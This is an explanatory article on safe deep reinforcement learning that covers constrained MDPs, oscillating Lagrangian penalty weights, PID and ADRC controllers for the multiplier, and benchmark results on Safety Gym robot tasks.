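# Constraints, penalties, shields and extra inputs in safe deep reinforcement learning, and why they can be brittle

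## Constrained reinforcement learning and what brittle means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The agent will sometimes do harmful things while it learns, which matters much more on a robot that shares a room with people than in a simulator. Safe reinforcement learning aims to collect reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, apply this goal to both training and deployment, the period of use afterwards. The usual methods often succeed, but they are also often brittle, meaning that their success depends on a narrow range of settings, a lucky starting point or conditions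 that stay exactly as they were in training.

### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

We can introduce the vocabulary with a small simulated task, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*. In its first level with hazards, a robot moves over a flat area containing a goal, eight circular hazards and a vase. The simplest robot, Point, has two controls, one for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards.

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action, which here is two numbers, one for each control. Point receives 60 numbers: 12 from its own motion sensors and 48 from a simulated lidar that detects the goal, the hazards and the vase separately. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps the state to an action. It is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, so the robot keeps trying slightly different moves.

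The reward at each step is (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the robot's distances to the goal before and after the step, and β is a fixed scale. The robot therefore gains reward when it approaches the goal and loses reward when it backs away. It gets a bonus for reaching the goal, and a new goal then appears somewhere else. The episode ends after 1,000 steps.

A good move now may only pay off fifty steps later, so the agent also needs a forecast. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under its current policy, usually with later rewards discounted a little. A second neural network learns to estimate it. The gap between how well an action turned out and how well the agent could expect to do from that state is the action's advantage, Â. Policy gradient methods use the advantage to adjust the policy network's weights θ, and *A Comprehensive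 Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which to move them:

ĝ = E[ ∇θ log πθ(a|s) · Â ]

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), works in rounds. Each round runs the current policy, estimates advantages from the results, and takes several gradient steps on that batch of experience. To keep single updates small, the objective stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, from its value at the start of the round. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement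 Learning*, call PPO the most widely used base algorithm for safety methods that work through an adjustable penalty.

### A limit in place of a penalty

The reward above contains no term for hazards. If the shortest way to the goal runs through one, the robot gains by driving through it. The standard remedy is to record harm separately, as a cost c that equals 1 at every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and to put a ceiling on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formulation that goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman:

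maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit, which the designer chooses. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit.

Definitions differ on whether later costs count for less, and this can make the same limit d a very different requirement. A robot that sits in a hazard for a whole 1,000-step episode accumulates a cost of 1,000 if every step counts fully, but less than 100 if each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The costs reported in the experiments below mostly count every step fully.

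Instead of setting a limit, a designer can choose a fixed penalty weight λ and train the agent on r − λc rather than r. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

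In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that post, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that nobody can translate a safety requirement into the right λ before running the algorithm. If λ is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a λ that eventually leads to a safe policy does not account for what happens during training. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and a limit on cost expresses this directly.

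Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost function must come from somewhere, and suggest learning it from human data. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do, since "do not hit a person" applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but they don't test it with an experiment. The firmer advantage of constraints is that people can understand the limit d. A designer knows before training what "at most 25 hazard steps in 1,000" means, but not what "λ = 3" means.

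### On average, in every episode, in every state

The J_C in the formula is an expectation, an average over many episodes, and this is only one of the things a safety limit can mean. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations. The differences that matter most here are these:

| The limit holds | Formula | For the robot |
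|---|---|---|
| on average | E[Σ c_t] ≤ 25 | hazard steps average 25 or fewer over many episodes |
| in every episode | P(Σ c_t ≤ 25) = 1 | no single episode has more than 25 |
| in every state | P(c_t = 0) = 1 for every step t | the robot never enters a hazard |

Most of the well-known algorithms constrain the average cost because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same value functions and gradients work for both. A limit on the average is also the weakest of the three constraints, because the harm in single episodes can vary widely even when the average stays within it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this in a toy example.

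Some safety limits must hold at every step, not just on average. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose hardware can be ruined if it exceeds its torque limit once. This kind of requirement is called a state-wise constraint. It is hard to learn by trial and error because learning to avoid violations normally takes a few violations. Engineers often enforce it with a separate filter outside the policy.

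A limit on probability falls between an average limit and an absolute one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit on average cost can guarantee this, but it can be much stricter than necessary. The probability of ever entering a hazard is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in hazards, so an average cost of at most 0.01 guarantees that the agent enters a hazard in no more than one episode in a hundred. But a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 500 steps has an average cost of 5, far over 0.01, even though it meets the probability limit for δ = 0.01. An average limit of 25 gives no guarantee about the probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway.

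### Four places to attach the safety machinery

Designers can intervene at four points in the training loop. They can change the objective by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward, with a weight λ (the Lagrange multiplier) that the algorithm adjusts during training. They can restrict each policy update to policies whose predicted cost stays within the limit. They can leave the policy as it is and check each action before it is executed, using a shield to block a move into a hazard or a correction step to replace it with the nearest safe move. Or they can add safety information to the policy's input, such as how many of the 25 permitted hazard steps the robot has left in the episode.

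Nothing prevents a designer from combining these.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Several of the best-documented results come from two related sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. It has three robots: Point, the two-wheeled Car, and the four-legged Doggo, which must learn to walk before it can avoid dangers. Each robot can be given three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button, or pushing a box to a target. Each task has a level 0 for debugging, with no dangers, and levels 1 and 2, with increasing numbers of them. Counting levels 1 and 2 for every robot and task gives 18 constrained tasks.

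The dangers include hazards (painted circles that the robot can pass through), fragile vases that it can knock about, solid pillars, and moving objects called "gremlins". The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one safe route. By default, the cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

Safety Gym does not set a cost limit, because Ray and colleagues think the designer should choose it. In their own experiments they used d = 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps, and later work adopted the same limit. "Safe" in this literature very often means only that a robot stays within this limit, so a "safe" robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe.

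*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged the collection and kept 25 as the cost limit in its experiments. It added robots, camera-based tasks and velocity tasks, in which a simulated body such as the four-legged Ant or the two-legged Walker2d earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. The results for plain PPO, which ignores cost, show how much pursuing reward can conflict with limiting cost. The Point robot incurred a cost of about 48 per episode on the level-1 Goal task and about 159 on level 2. Ant broke the speed limit in about 944 of every 1,000 steps. Adding an adjustable penalty to PPO cut cost on the velocity tasks by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent.

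All of this happens in simulation, and Ji and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over well to complex real applications. The tasks are mainly useful for comparing methods, since many groups have run many methods on the same robots with the same limit.

### Five meanings of "brittle"

Papers on these methods report several kinds of trouble under similar words, and a fix for one can leave the others untouched.

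Oscillation is the easiest form of brittleness to see. During training, the cost climbs above the limit d, falls far below it, and climbs again. The curve of cost per episode against training time shows how far the cost swings around d and how much of training it spends above d. Ji and colleagues sorted training episodes into bands from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe". A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty fell into the two extreme bands more often than constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts the policy update.

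A run can also do a lot of damage before it converges, with or without swings. Ray and colleagues measure this by the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the target rate is 0.025. Even a run that hits this target exactly takes 250,000 unsafe steps in ten million. The cost rate can't replace the curve because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a wildly swinging run and a steady one may have the same rate.

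A method can also be sensitive to its settings, the numbers a designer chooses before training, such as the starting value of λ or how fast it changes. To measure this, researchers retrain with one setting changed at a time and compare the final reward and cost. A method is robust if it works across a wide range of values and brittle if it works only near one. Details of the code can matter as much as the published settings. Ji and colleagues compared three software libraries' versions of TRPO-Lagrangian, a penalty method, on a task where a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit. One version earned 72 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward at 2.4 times the permitted cost. Another incurred almost no cost but earned only 5 per cent of the reward. The third earned 71 per cent and stayed within the cost limit.

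Some of that gap may be luck, since the comparison used few seeds. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and the spread across seeds shows how repeatable a result is. Researchers usually report this spread as a standard deviation, but the share of seeds that break the limit would often be more useful. On a task where Point circles inside a boundary, Spoor and colleagues trained ten seeds of PPO with an adjustable penalty and a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 19.9, comfortably under the limit, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the costs follow a bell curve, a company that trains one robot in a single run has about a one in four chance of ending up over the limit.

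In the last sense, a policy is brittle if it was safe when training ended but becomes unsafe when it meets something new. Shuffled layouts test this only weakly, because the same generator produces the training and test layouts. Ray and colleagues propose two harder tests. One keeps the task and changes the safety requirements, for example by moving a robot from level 1 to level 2. The other keeps the requirements and changes the task, to see whether the agent still behaves safely as it learns the new goal. In both, the agent continues to learn after the change. A stricter test freezes the policy, alters the surroundings or the robot's body, and compares the cost before and after.

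## The oscillating penalty weight in Safety Gym

The most common way to enforce a cost limit is to put an adjustable penalty weight λ on cost. This takes little extra code, and Ray and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as CPO in Safety Gym. But cost and λ often oscillate for much of training, and the robot exceeds its limit on every upswing in cost. The update rule causes these oscillations, and control engineers have long known how to damp such swings.

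### Turning a limit into a price

The Lagrangian puts the reward and the cost limit into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. If a fixed policy is over the limit, J_C − d is positive, so L falls without bound as λ grows. If it is within the limit, the lowest value L can take is J_R. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

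Suppose one policy earns a reward of 20 with a cost of 48, another earns 15 with a cost of 25, and the cost limit is 25. The Lagrangian is 20 − 23λ for the first policy and 15 for the second, so the second scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.22. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small downhill step gives the standard update:

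λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. λ rises while the robot's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the robot for incurring cost. λ stops changing only when cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero because the robot stays within the limit without a penalty.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

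PPO-Lagrangian adds this update to PPO. OmniSafe is a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* uses the level-1 Goal task with the Point robot as its example, and one sample configuration uses 20,000 steps per round.

The round begins with 20 full episodes under the current policy. The program records reward and cost at every step, then averages the episodes' total costs. Say the average is 48, about what plain PPO incurs on this task. That is 23 over the limit, so with η = 0.001 the update raises λ by 0.023.

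Next the program works out advantages. It keeps two value networks, one that forecasts reward and one that forecasts cost, so every action gets a reward advantage Â_R and a cost advantage Â_C. PPO then trains on a mixture of the two:

Â = (Â_R − λÂ_C) / (1 + λ)

For an action with Â_R = 2 and Â_C = 1, the mixture is 0.5 at λ = 1, which makes the action more probable, and −0.25 at λ = 3, which makes it less probable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide by 1 + λ because a large λ would otherwise change the policy too much.

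PPO takes its gradient steps on this mixture, the program refits both value networks, and a new round starts. Each round, λ responds to a single noisy number, the average cost of about 20 episodes.

OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to the starting value of λ and to η. Large values of either can leave the agent with little reward, and small values can leave it over the limit.

### Slow multipliers and unsafe policies

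Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to the best policy that stays within the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy.

The reason is clearest in the extreme case, where the policy has time to become optimal for each value of λ before λ moves again. Let D(λ) be the highest value that L can reach at a given λ. For any single policy, L is a straight line in λ, so D is the maximum of a set of straight lines and is therefore convex, meaning it curves upwards. The slope of D is −(J_C − d), measured at the best policy for that λ, so the update rule is ordinary gradient descent towards the minimum of D. If λ moves quickly, the cost is measured on a policy that has only partly adapted, and the step may go the wrong way.

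If λ rises slowly, training begins with a long run of unsafe policies. In the Point example, λ rises by 0.023 per round. If the cost stayed at 48, λ would need 44 rounds to climb from 0 to 1. That is 880,000 steps, more than 40,000 of them inside a hazard. The real figure depends on how early the robot starts to respond, but the algorithm trains every policy along the way with too low a penalty weight. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, conclude that the Lagrangian method offers safety only once training has converged, so it may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

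### A spring without friction

Adjusting λ faster shortens the unsafe phase but can cause oscillations. Platt and Barr explained these oscillations in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), using an equation from mechanics.

Write f for the quantity to minimise, here −J_R, and g for the excess cost J_C − d. Treat training as continuous, with a dot for the rate of change over time. The policy weights θ and the multiplier then follow

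θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg

where α plays the part of the learning rate η. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The term αg∇g acts as the spring, pulling the system towards the limit with a force that grows with distance. The term Aθ̇ is friction, and the damping matrix A consists of the curvatures of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction, the system loses energy and settles on the constraint, provided that it stays bounded. A quadratic objective with linear constraints always has this friction. On a decoding problem with a linear objective, they found that the oscillations never died down until they added a quadratic penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise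 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to this idea. The curvature of a neural network policy's reward is not guaranteed, so neither is the friction.

A minimal example without damping has one adjustable number, x. Reward and cost both equal x, and the cost limit is 1, so the best answer is x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1), where λ is the penalty weight. Its slope in x is 1 − λ, so x stops moving only when λ = 1. The run starts at x = 1.5 and λ = 1. Each step adds 0.1(1 − λ) to x and 0.1(x − 1) to λ, using the old values of both.

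| Step | x (the cost) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 47 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 63 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

By step 16 the cost is back within the limit, but λ has risen to its peak, so x keeps falling. By the time λ is back at about 1, x is far too low, and the same thing then happens in the other direction. Together, x and λ circle the solution about every 63 steps, and their squared distance from it grows by 1 per cent per step. At step 169, in the third lap, λ reaches zero, its minimum. From then on the system repeats nearly the same loop forever, with the cost peaking at about 2.1, twice the limit, each time.

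The growth comes from taking finite steps. If λ moves first and x then uses the new λ, the circling continues at a constant size. (OmniSafe's code updates λ before the policy, although its explanatory text describes the reverse order.) No step size stops the circling, because reward and cost are both straight lines and A is zero.

Adding one term to the penalty weight stops the oscillation. Let the weight be I + (x − 1), where I is the running total previously called λ and x − 1 is the current excess. Starting from x = 1.5 and I = 1, x falls to 0.83, rises to 1.03 and settles at 1. In the spring equation, the new term adds friction of strength 1. In this toy system, any strength between about 0.1 and 20 leads to convergence near the solution. Below that range, the friction is too weak to offset the growth from finite steps. Above it, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

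### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues brought this extra term to safe reinforcement learning in 2020. In most Safety Gym tasks, they had seen cost oscillate around the limit, or overshoot it and come back slowly. In one run with the four-legged Doggo robot pressing buttons, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind cost (a 90-degree phase shift). The table above shows the same lag, with x peaking at step 0 and λ peaking 16 steps into a 63-step cycle.

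The shift is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. A controller is any rule that adjusts an input to hold a measurement at a target, as cruise control adjusts the throttle to hold a speed. Integral control sets the input from the accumulated error, and the standard λ update does exactly this, since λ is a running sum of past violations. Most industrial controllers add two more terms, one proportional to the present error and one to its rate of change (the derivative), which gives the name PID. Stooke and colleagues applied the same rule to λ:

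λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

The proportional term uses the current excess cost, Δ = J_C − d. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ as soon as the cost comes back, which adds the missing damping.

The integral term uses I, the sum of all past Δ, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. With K_P and K_D set to zero, only this term remains, and the rule reduces to the standard update. The integral term is necessary because a purely proportional λ would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit, leaving no penalty to hold the cost there. In the toy system, a proportional term of strength 1 alone makes x settle at 2, twice the limit.

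The derivative term uses ∂, which is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. If the cost is climbing fast, this term can raise λ while the robot is still within its limit. In one test, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit for Point from 10 to 35 partway through training. With derivative control, the cost rose slowly to the new limit and overshot it less.

Measured costs are noisy, so they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms over many rounds and computed the derivative from costs 15 rounds apart.

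The main experiment swept the multiplier's learning rate, K_I, over several orders of magnitude on four tasks, with four runs per setting. On Doggo's level-2 Goal task, raising K_I in the plain method made the swings shorter and smaller until they vanished, without any new terms, but it also lowered the reward. Results on Doggo's button task explained the drop. With K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one round to the next. The policy update consists almost entirely of cost avoidance when λ is huge and reward seeking when λ is near zero, so the robot never gets a sustained period of learning both.

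Adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 kept the swings low and the reward good. On Doggo's Goal task, most of the oscillation fell to the level of the noise for every K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, a thousandfold working range. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

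### Ten times the reward, ten times the price

Even a well-damped λ depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct λ becomes 10 times as large. A controller with the old gains then has to raise λ 10 times as far at the old speed.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on Point's level-1 Goal task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. With fixed gains, the three versions trained very differently. Multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing all the gains by 10, and in one run λ had still not reached its final value when training ended. Their remedy rescales the cost gradient at every update to match the length of the reward gradient. A λ of 1 then always gives the two gradients equal influence, and the training curves for the three scales became almost identical.

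This matters outside the test because the balance between reward and penalty can drift within a single run. A robot that has just learned to walk collects far more reward per episode than it did at the start, so the right penalty weight rises while the controller is still adjusting toward it.

### A controller that estimates the drift

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the problem of drift in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They attribute the remaining swings partly to the lag in integral control and partly to policy updates, each of which changes how cost responds to λ. PID gains that suit one task or stage of training may not suit the next. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from 1998 that treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it continuously and cancels it.

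They model the cost's acceleration as f − λ, where λ pushes the cost down and f is an unknown force that combines the effects of reward learning, noise and the changing policy. A small calculation called an observer compares how the cost moved with how λ alone would have moved it, and attributes the difference to f. The controller then adds the estimate f̂ to λ to cancel the force. A gain ω_o sets how fast the estimate adapts.

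A moving target r also replaces the fixed limit d. It starts at the robot's current cost and falls gradually to d. If the robot starts at a steady cost of 75 with a limit of 25, and the target's speed setting c_r is 0.1, the target is about 45 after 20 time units and 27 after 50. This avoids a sharp jump in λ at the start by deliberately tolerating early violations.

With e = J_C − r for the distance from the target, the full rule is

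λ = max(0, k_ap·e + k_ad·ė + f̂ − r̈)

Zhang and colleagues expand f̂ into a sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms. ADRC is therefore a PID controller with a moving target. Its three gains all depend on ω_o, which the program recomputes during training.

They tested it on twelve combinations of robot and task, with four base algorithms and five seeds each. The table shows four of the results with PPO. Each cell gives the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, followed by the average cost. Racecar is another wheeled robot.

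| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
| Car, circle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| Racecar, goal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
| Racecar, push | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

These are large improvements over PID, but ADRC's average cost is still above the limit on three of the four tasks, and the improvements don't appear in every experiment. When Racecar pressed buttons with two base algorithms that learn from stored experience, ADRC broke the limit in about 85 per cent of episodes, roughly the same as PID, while the plain update broke it in 72 to 76 per cent.

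It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from estimating the disturbance. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, an ω_o of 1 would make the integral gain 10 times and the derivative gain about 100 times as large as in their PID baseline, so ADRC may partly be winning because its gains are larger. On Racecar's goal task, they tested one version with the moving target but with gains fixed to match PID, and another with the adaptive gains but no moving target. One version broke the limit in 54 per cent of episodes and the other in 65 per cent, compared with 79 for PID and 33 for full ADRC. Both parts seem to help, but the main text and the appendix differ on which figure belongs to which version.

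ADRC's improved safety sometimes comes with lower reward. On the velocity task for the one-legged Hopper, ADRC with PPO cut the violation rate from 40 to 17 per cent but earned 15 per cent less reward than PID. With TRPO, a close relative of PPO, the violation rate fell from 39 per cent to under 1, and the reward was a quarter lower. On the Swimmer task, however, ADRC with TRPO earned more reward than PID and had fewer violations. For the navigation tasks, the tables report only violations and cost, and the rewards appear as training curves.

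### Fewer swings, more settings

The case for using better control to reduce oscillation is strong. The spring equation has no friction term, a proportional term adds one, and the swings shrink as predicted in the Safety Gym sweeps. This comes close to solving the oscillation, but oscillation is only part of the problem.

The objection is that every new controller has more settings to choose. The plain update has two, the starting λ and η. The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues has three gains, two smoothing constants and the delay in the derivative. ADRC replaces the three gains with k_ap, k_ad and c_r, keeps the smoothing and the delay, and needs a procedure for setting ω_o. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the policy's own learning rate should also change with λ. In their driving example, a rate of 0.0006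 worked better at λ = 1 and 0.0003 at λ = 5. Their practical algorithm lowers the rate as λ rises, and needs two constants in addition to the three PID gains.

The number of settings is a poor measure of brittleness, though, because three settings that each work over a thousandfold range are easier to tune than one that works only in a narrow band. It matters more whether gains that work on one task also work on another, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

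*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. On Hopper's velocity task, PID earned a reward of 1,579 and the plain update 607, both within the limit. On Point's Goal task, PID earned only 6.4 and the plain update 21.8, at costs of 25.1 and 22.0. PID held the cost near the limit there but lost most of the reward, and it did about as badly on Car's Goal task. PID gains that suit a speed limit may be wrong for steering between hazards.

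ADRC is meant to remove this kind of retuning, but Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity tests cast some doubt on that. When Car pushed a box with PPO, ADRC broke the limit in 16 per cent of episodes at k_ap = 0.1 and in 86 per cent at k_ap = 1, which is worse than PID (67 per cent) and the plain update (46 per cent). At five evenly spaced values of c_r from 0.05 to 0.25, the rate was 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 per cent. A real effect of c_r is unlikely to rise and fall like that, so much of the variation probably comes from the random seed. The plain update doesn't use c_r, yet its rate on the same task was 68 per cent in the main comparison and 46 per cent in the sensitivity tests. With this much noise, it is hard to tell which settings are good.

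The program computes a safe minimum for ω_o from recorded costs, using the largest ratio so far between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. As written, the formula divides by a number close to zero whenever two successive rounds have almost the same cost, which could push the gains very high. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average cost stays near its target under their model, with an error that shrinks as ω_o grows. They call that model a local abstraction, and they don't claim that every episode is safe or that the policy ends up optimal.

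The reply from control theory is right about the swings but only partly right about brittleness. A proportional term is worth adding to the plain update because it takes one line of code and reduced violations across most of the range tested in the 2020 sweeps. Rescaling the gradients is nearly as easy and removes the dependence on reward units. The evidence for more elaborate controllers is weaker, and anyone who adopts one should check both reward and cost on their own task.

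## A study of 2,480 runs on choosing the penalty weight

A designer could also skip the controller, try many fixed penalty weights and keep the best one. Spoor and colleagues did this on a scale few research groups could afford. They first published the study in October 2025 as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. That version covered four tasks and one cost limit, and they expanded it in March 2026.

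### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

The enlarged study uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run under a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the last. They used ten seeds per value, trained each run for 35 million steps, and averaged reward and cost over the last 5 per cent of training.

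From these averages they drew a smoothed curve of cost against λ and read off λ*, the weight at which the curve crosses the cost limit. They then trained new policies in three ways: with λ fixed at λ*, with the plain update, and with the PID rule. They did this for two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for the Point robot and 25 and 400 for the running tasks. The total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs, which would take a 16-core computer 148 days.

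At a limit of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons. It also varied widely with the limit within a single task. Hopper's λ* was 1.11 at a limit of 25 and 0.07 at 400, which is below the lowest weight in the sweep. Spoor and colleagues had rescaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues proposed, but this did not produce one weight that suits every task.

### What a stricter limit costs

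Each λ yields a policy whose average cost and average reward we can plot as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis. The Pareto frontier is the upper edge of these points, where no other policy earns more reward at the same or lower cost. Spoor and colleagues call their frontier empirical because it shows the best policies PPO found, and a better algorithm might reach a higher frontier.

The slope of the frontier is the reward the robot gains for each extra unit of permitted cost. The limit is restrictive where the frontier is steep, because tightening it a little loses a lot of reward. On flat parts of the frontier, the robot can be made safer with almost no loss of reward.

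The slope is also closely related to λ. Training with a fixed weight maximises J_R − λJ_C, and all points with the same score lie on a straight line of slope λ. The best policy is where the highest such line touches the frontier, so the frontier's slope there equals λ. (With rescaled gradients, the slope is λ times the scaling factor.)

The frontiers have very different shapes. PointCircle's is steep below a cost of about 20 and flatter above it. The steepest part is probably close to zero, because policies with a cost of 4 or 5 earned 43 to 45, compared with 46 at a cost of 23.

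PointButton's frontier has roughly the same slope throughout, so every reduction in cost lowers the reward. The plain update earned a reward of 5.6 with a cost limit of 25 and 0.5 with a limit of 10. For comparison, unconstrained PPO earned 27 at a cost of 152 after 10 million steps, according to the benchmark tables in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*.

Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat from there to 300, and steep again beyond. The plain update earned an average reward of 1,683 with a cost limit of either 25 or 400. Raising the limit increased the average cost from 25 to 358, which means Hopper broke the speed limit in 333 more steps per episode.

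Spoor and colleagues also compare slopes between tasks and conclude that the speed limits are more restrictive than the navigation limits. This conclusion is less convincing, because the slope depends on the scale of the rewards, which are much larger on the running tasks. Slopes are informative within a task, but comparing tasks would require something like the percentage of reward lost.

### Averages that hide failed runs

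The table covers seven of the study's sixteen combinations of task and cost limit. Each cell shows the average reward, then the average cost with its standard deviation. The last column shows the method with the highest average reward among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Plain update | PID | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle, 10 | 43.4; 3.9 ± 2.6 | 42.4; 9.6 ± 2.4 | 41.3; 4.1 ± 4.0 | fixed |
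| PointCircle, 25 | 45.2; 4.8 ± 3.9 | 41.8; 19.9 ± 7.7 | 46.1; 23.4 ± 6.6 | PID |
| PointButton, 10 | 0.3; 11.4 ± 2.1 | 0.5; 7.8 ± 1.5 | 3.8; 15.6 ± 4.3 | plain |
| PointButton, 25 | 3.8; 14.1 ± 4.9 | 5.6; 26.7 ± 2.3 | 5.4; 24.9 ± 8.4 | PID |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8; 25.48 ± 1.82 | 22.8; 25.52 ± 0.56 | 24.7; 30.84 ± 1.98 | none |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,088; 284 ± 428 | 2,940; 315 ± 191 | 3,366; 387 ± 62 | fixed |
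| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 | PID |

The fixed weight's win on HalfCheetah is misleading. Its average cost of 284 is well below the limit of 400, but the standard deviation is 428. If all ten runs had stayed between 0 and 400 with that average, their standard deviation would have been at most about 190, so at least one run must have broken the limit.

Three of the ten runs probably exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin. Seven runs with a reward of 2,800 and a cost of 5, plus three with a reward of 7,100 and a cost of 935, would almost exactly reproduce the averages and standard deviations of both reward and cost, including the reward's standard deviation of 1,972. Unconstrained PPO had a reward of 6,922 and a cost of 919 on this task in OmniSafe's benchmark. If this reconstruction is right, three runs behaved as if there were no penalty, seven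 hardly ever broke the speed limit, and none ended near the permitted cost. By the same arithmetic, at least one run exceeded the cost limit in six of the fifteen winning entries, if the standard deviations measure the spread across seeds.

A fixed weight is prone to this kind of split. If the frontier is nearly straight between a slow policy and a fast one, a λ equal to its slope gives both about the same score, so where a run ends up depends on chance. An adjustable λ rises when the cost goes too high, which pushes stray runs back toward lower cost.

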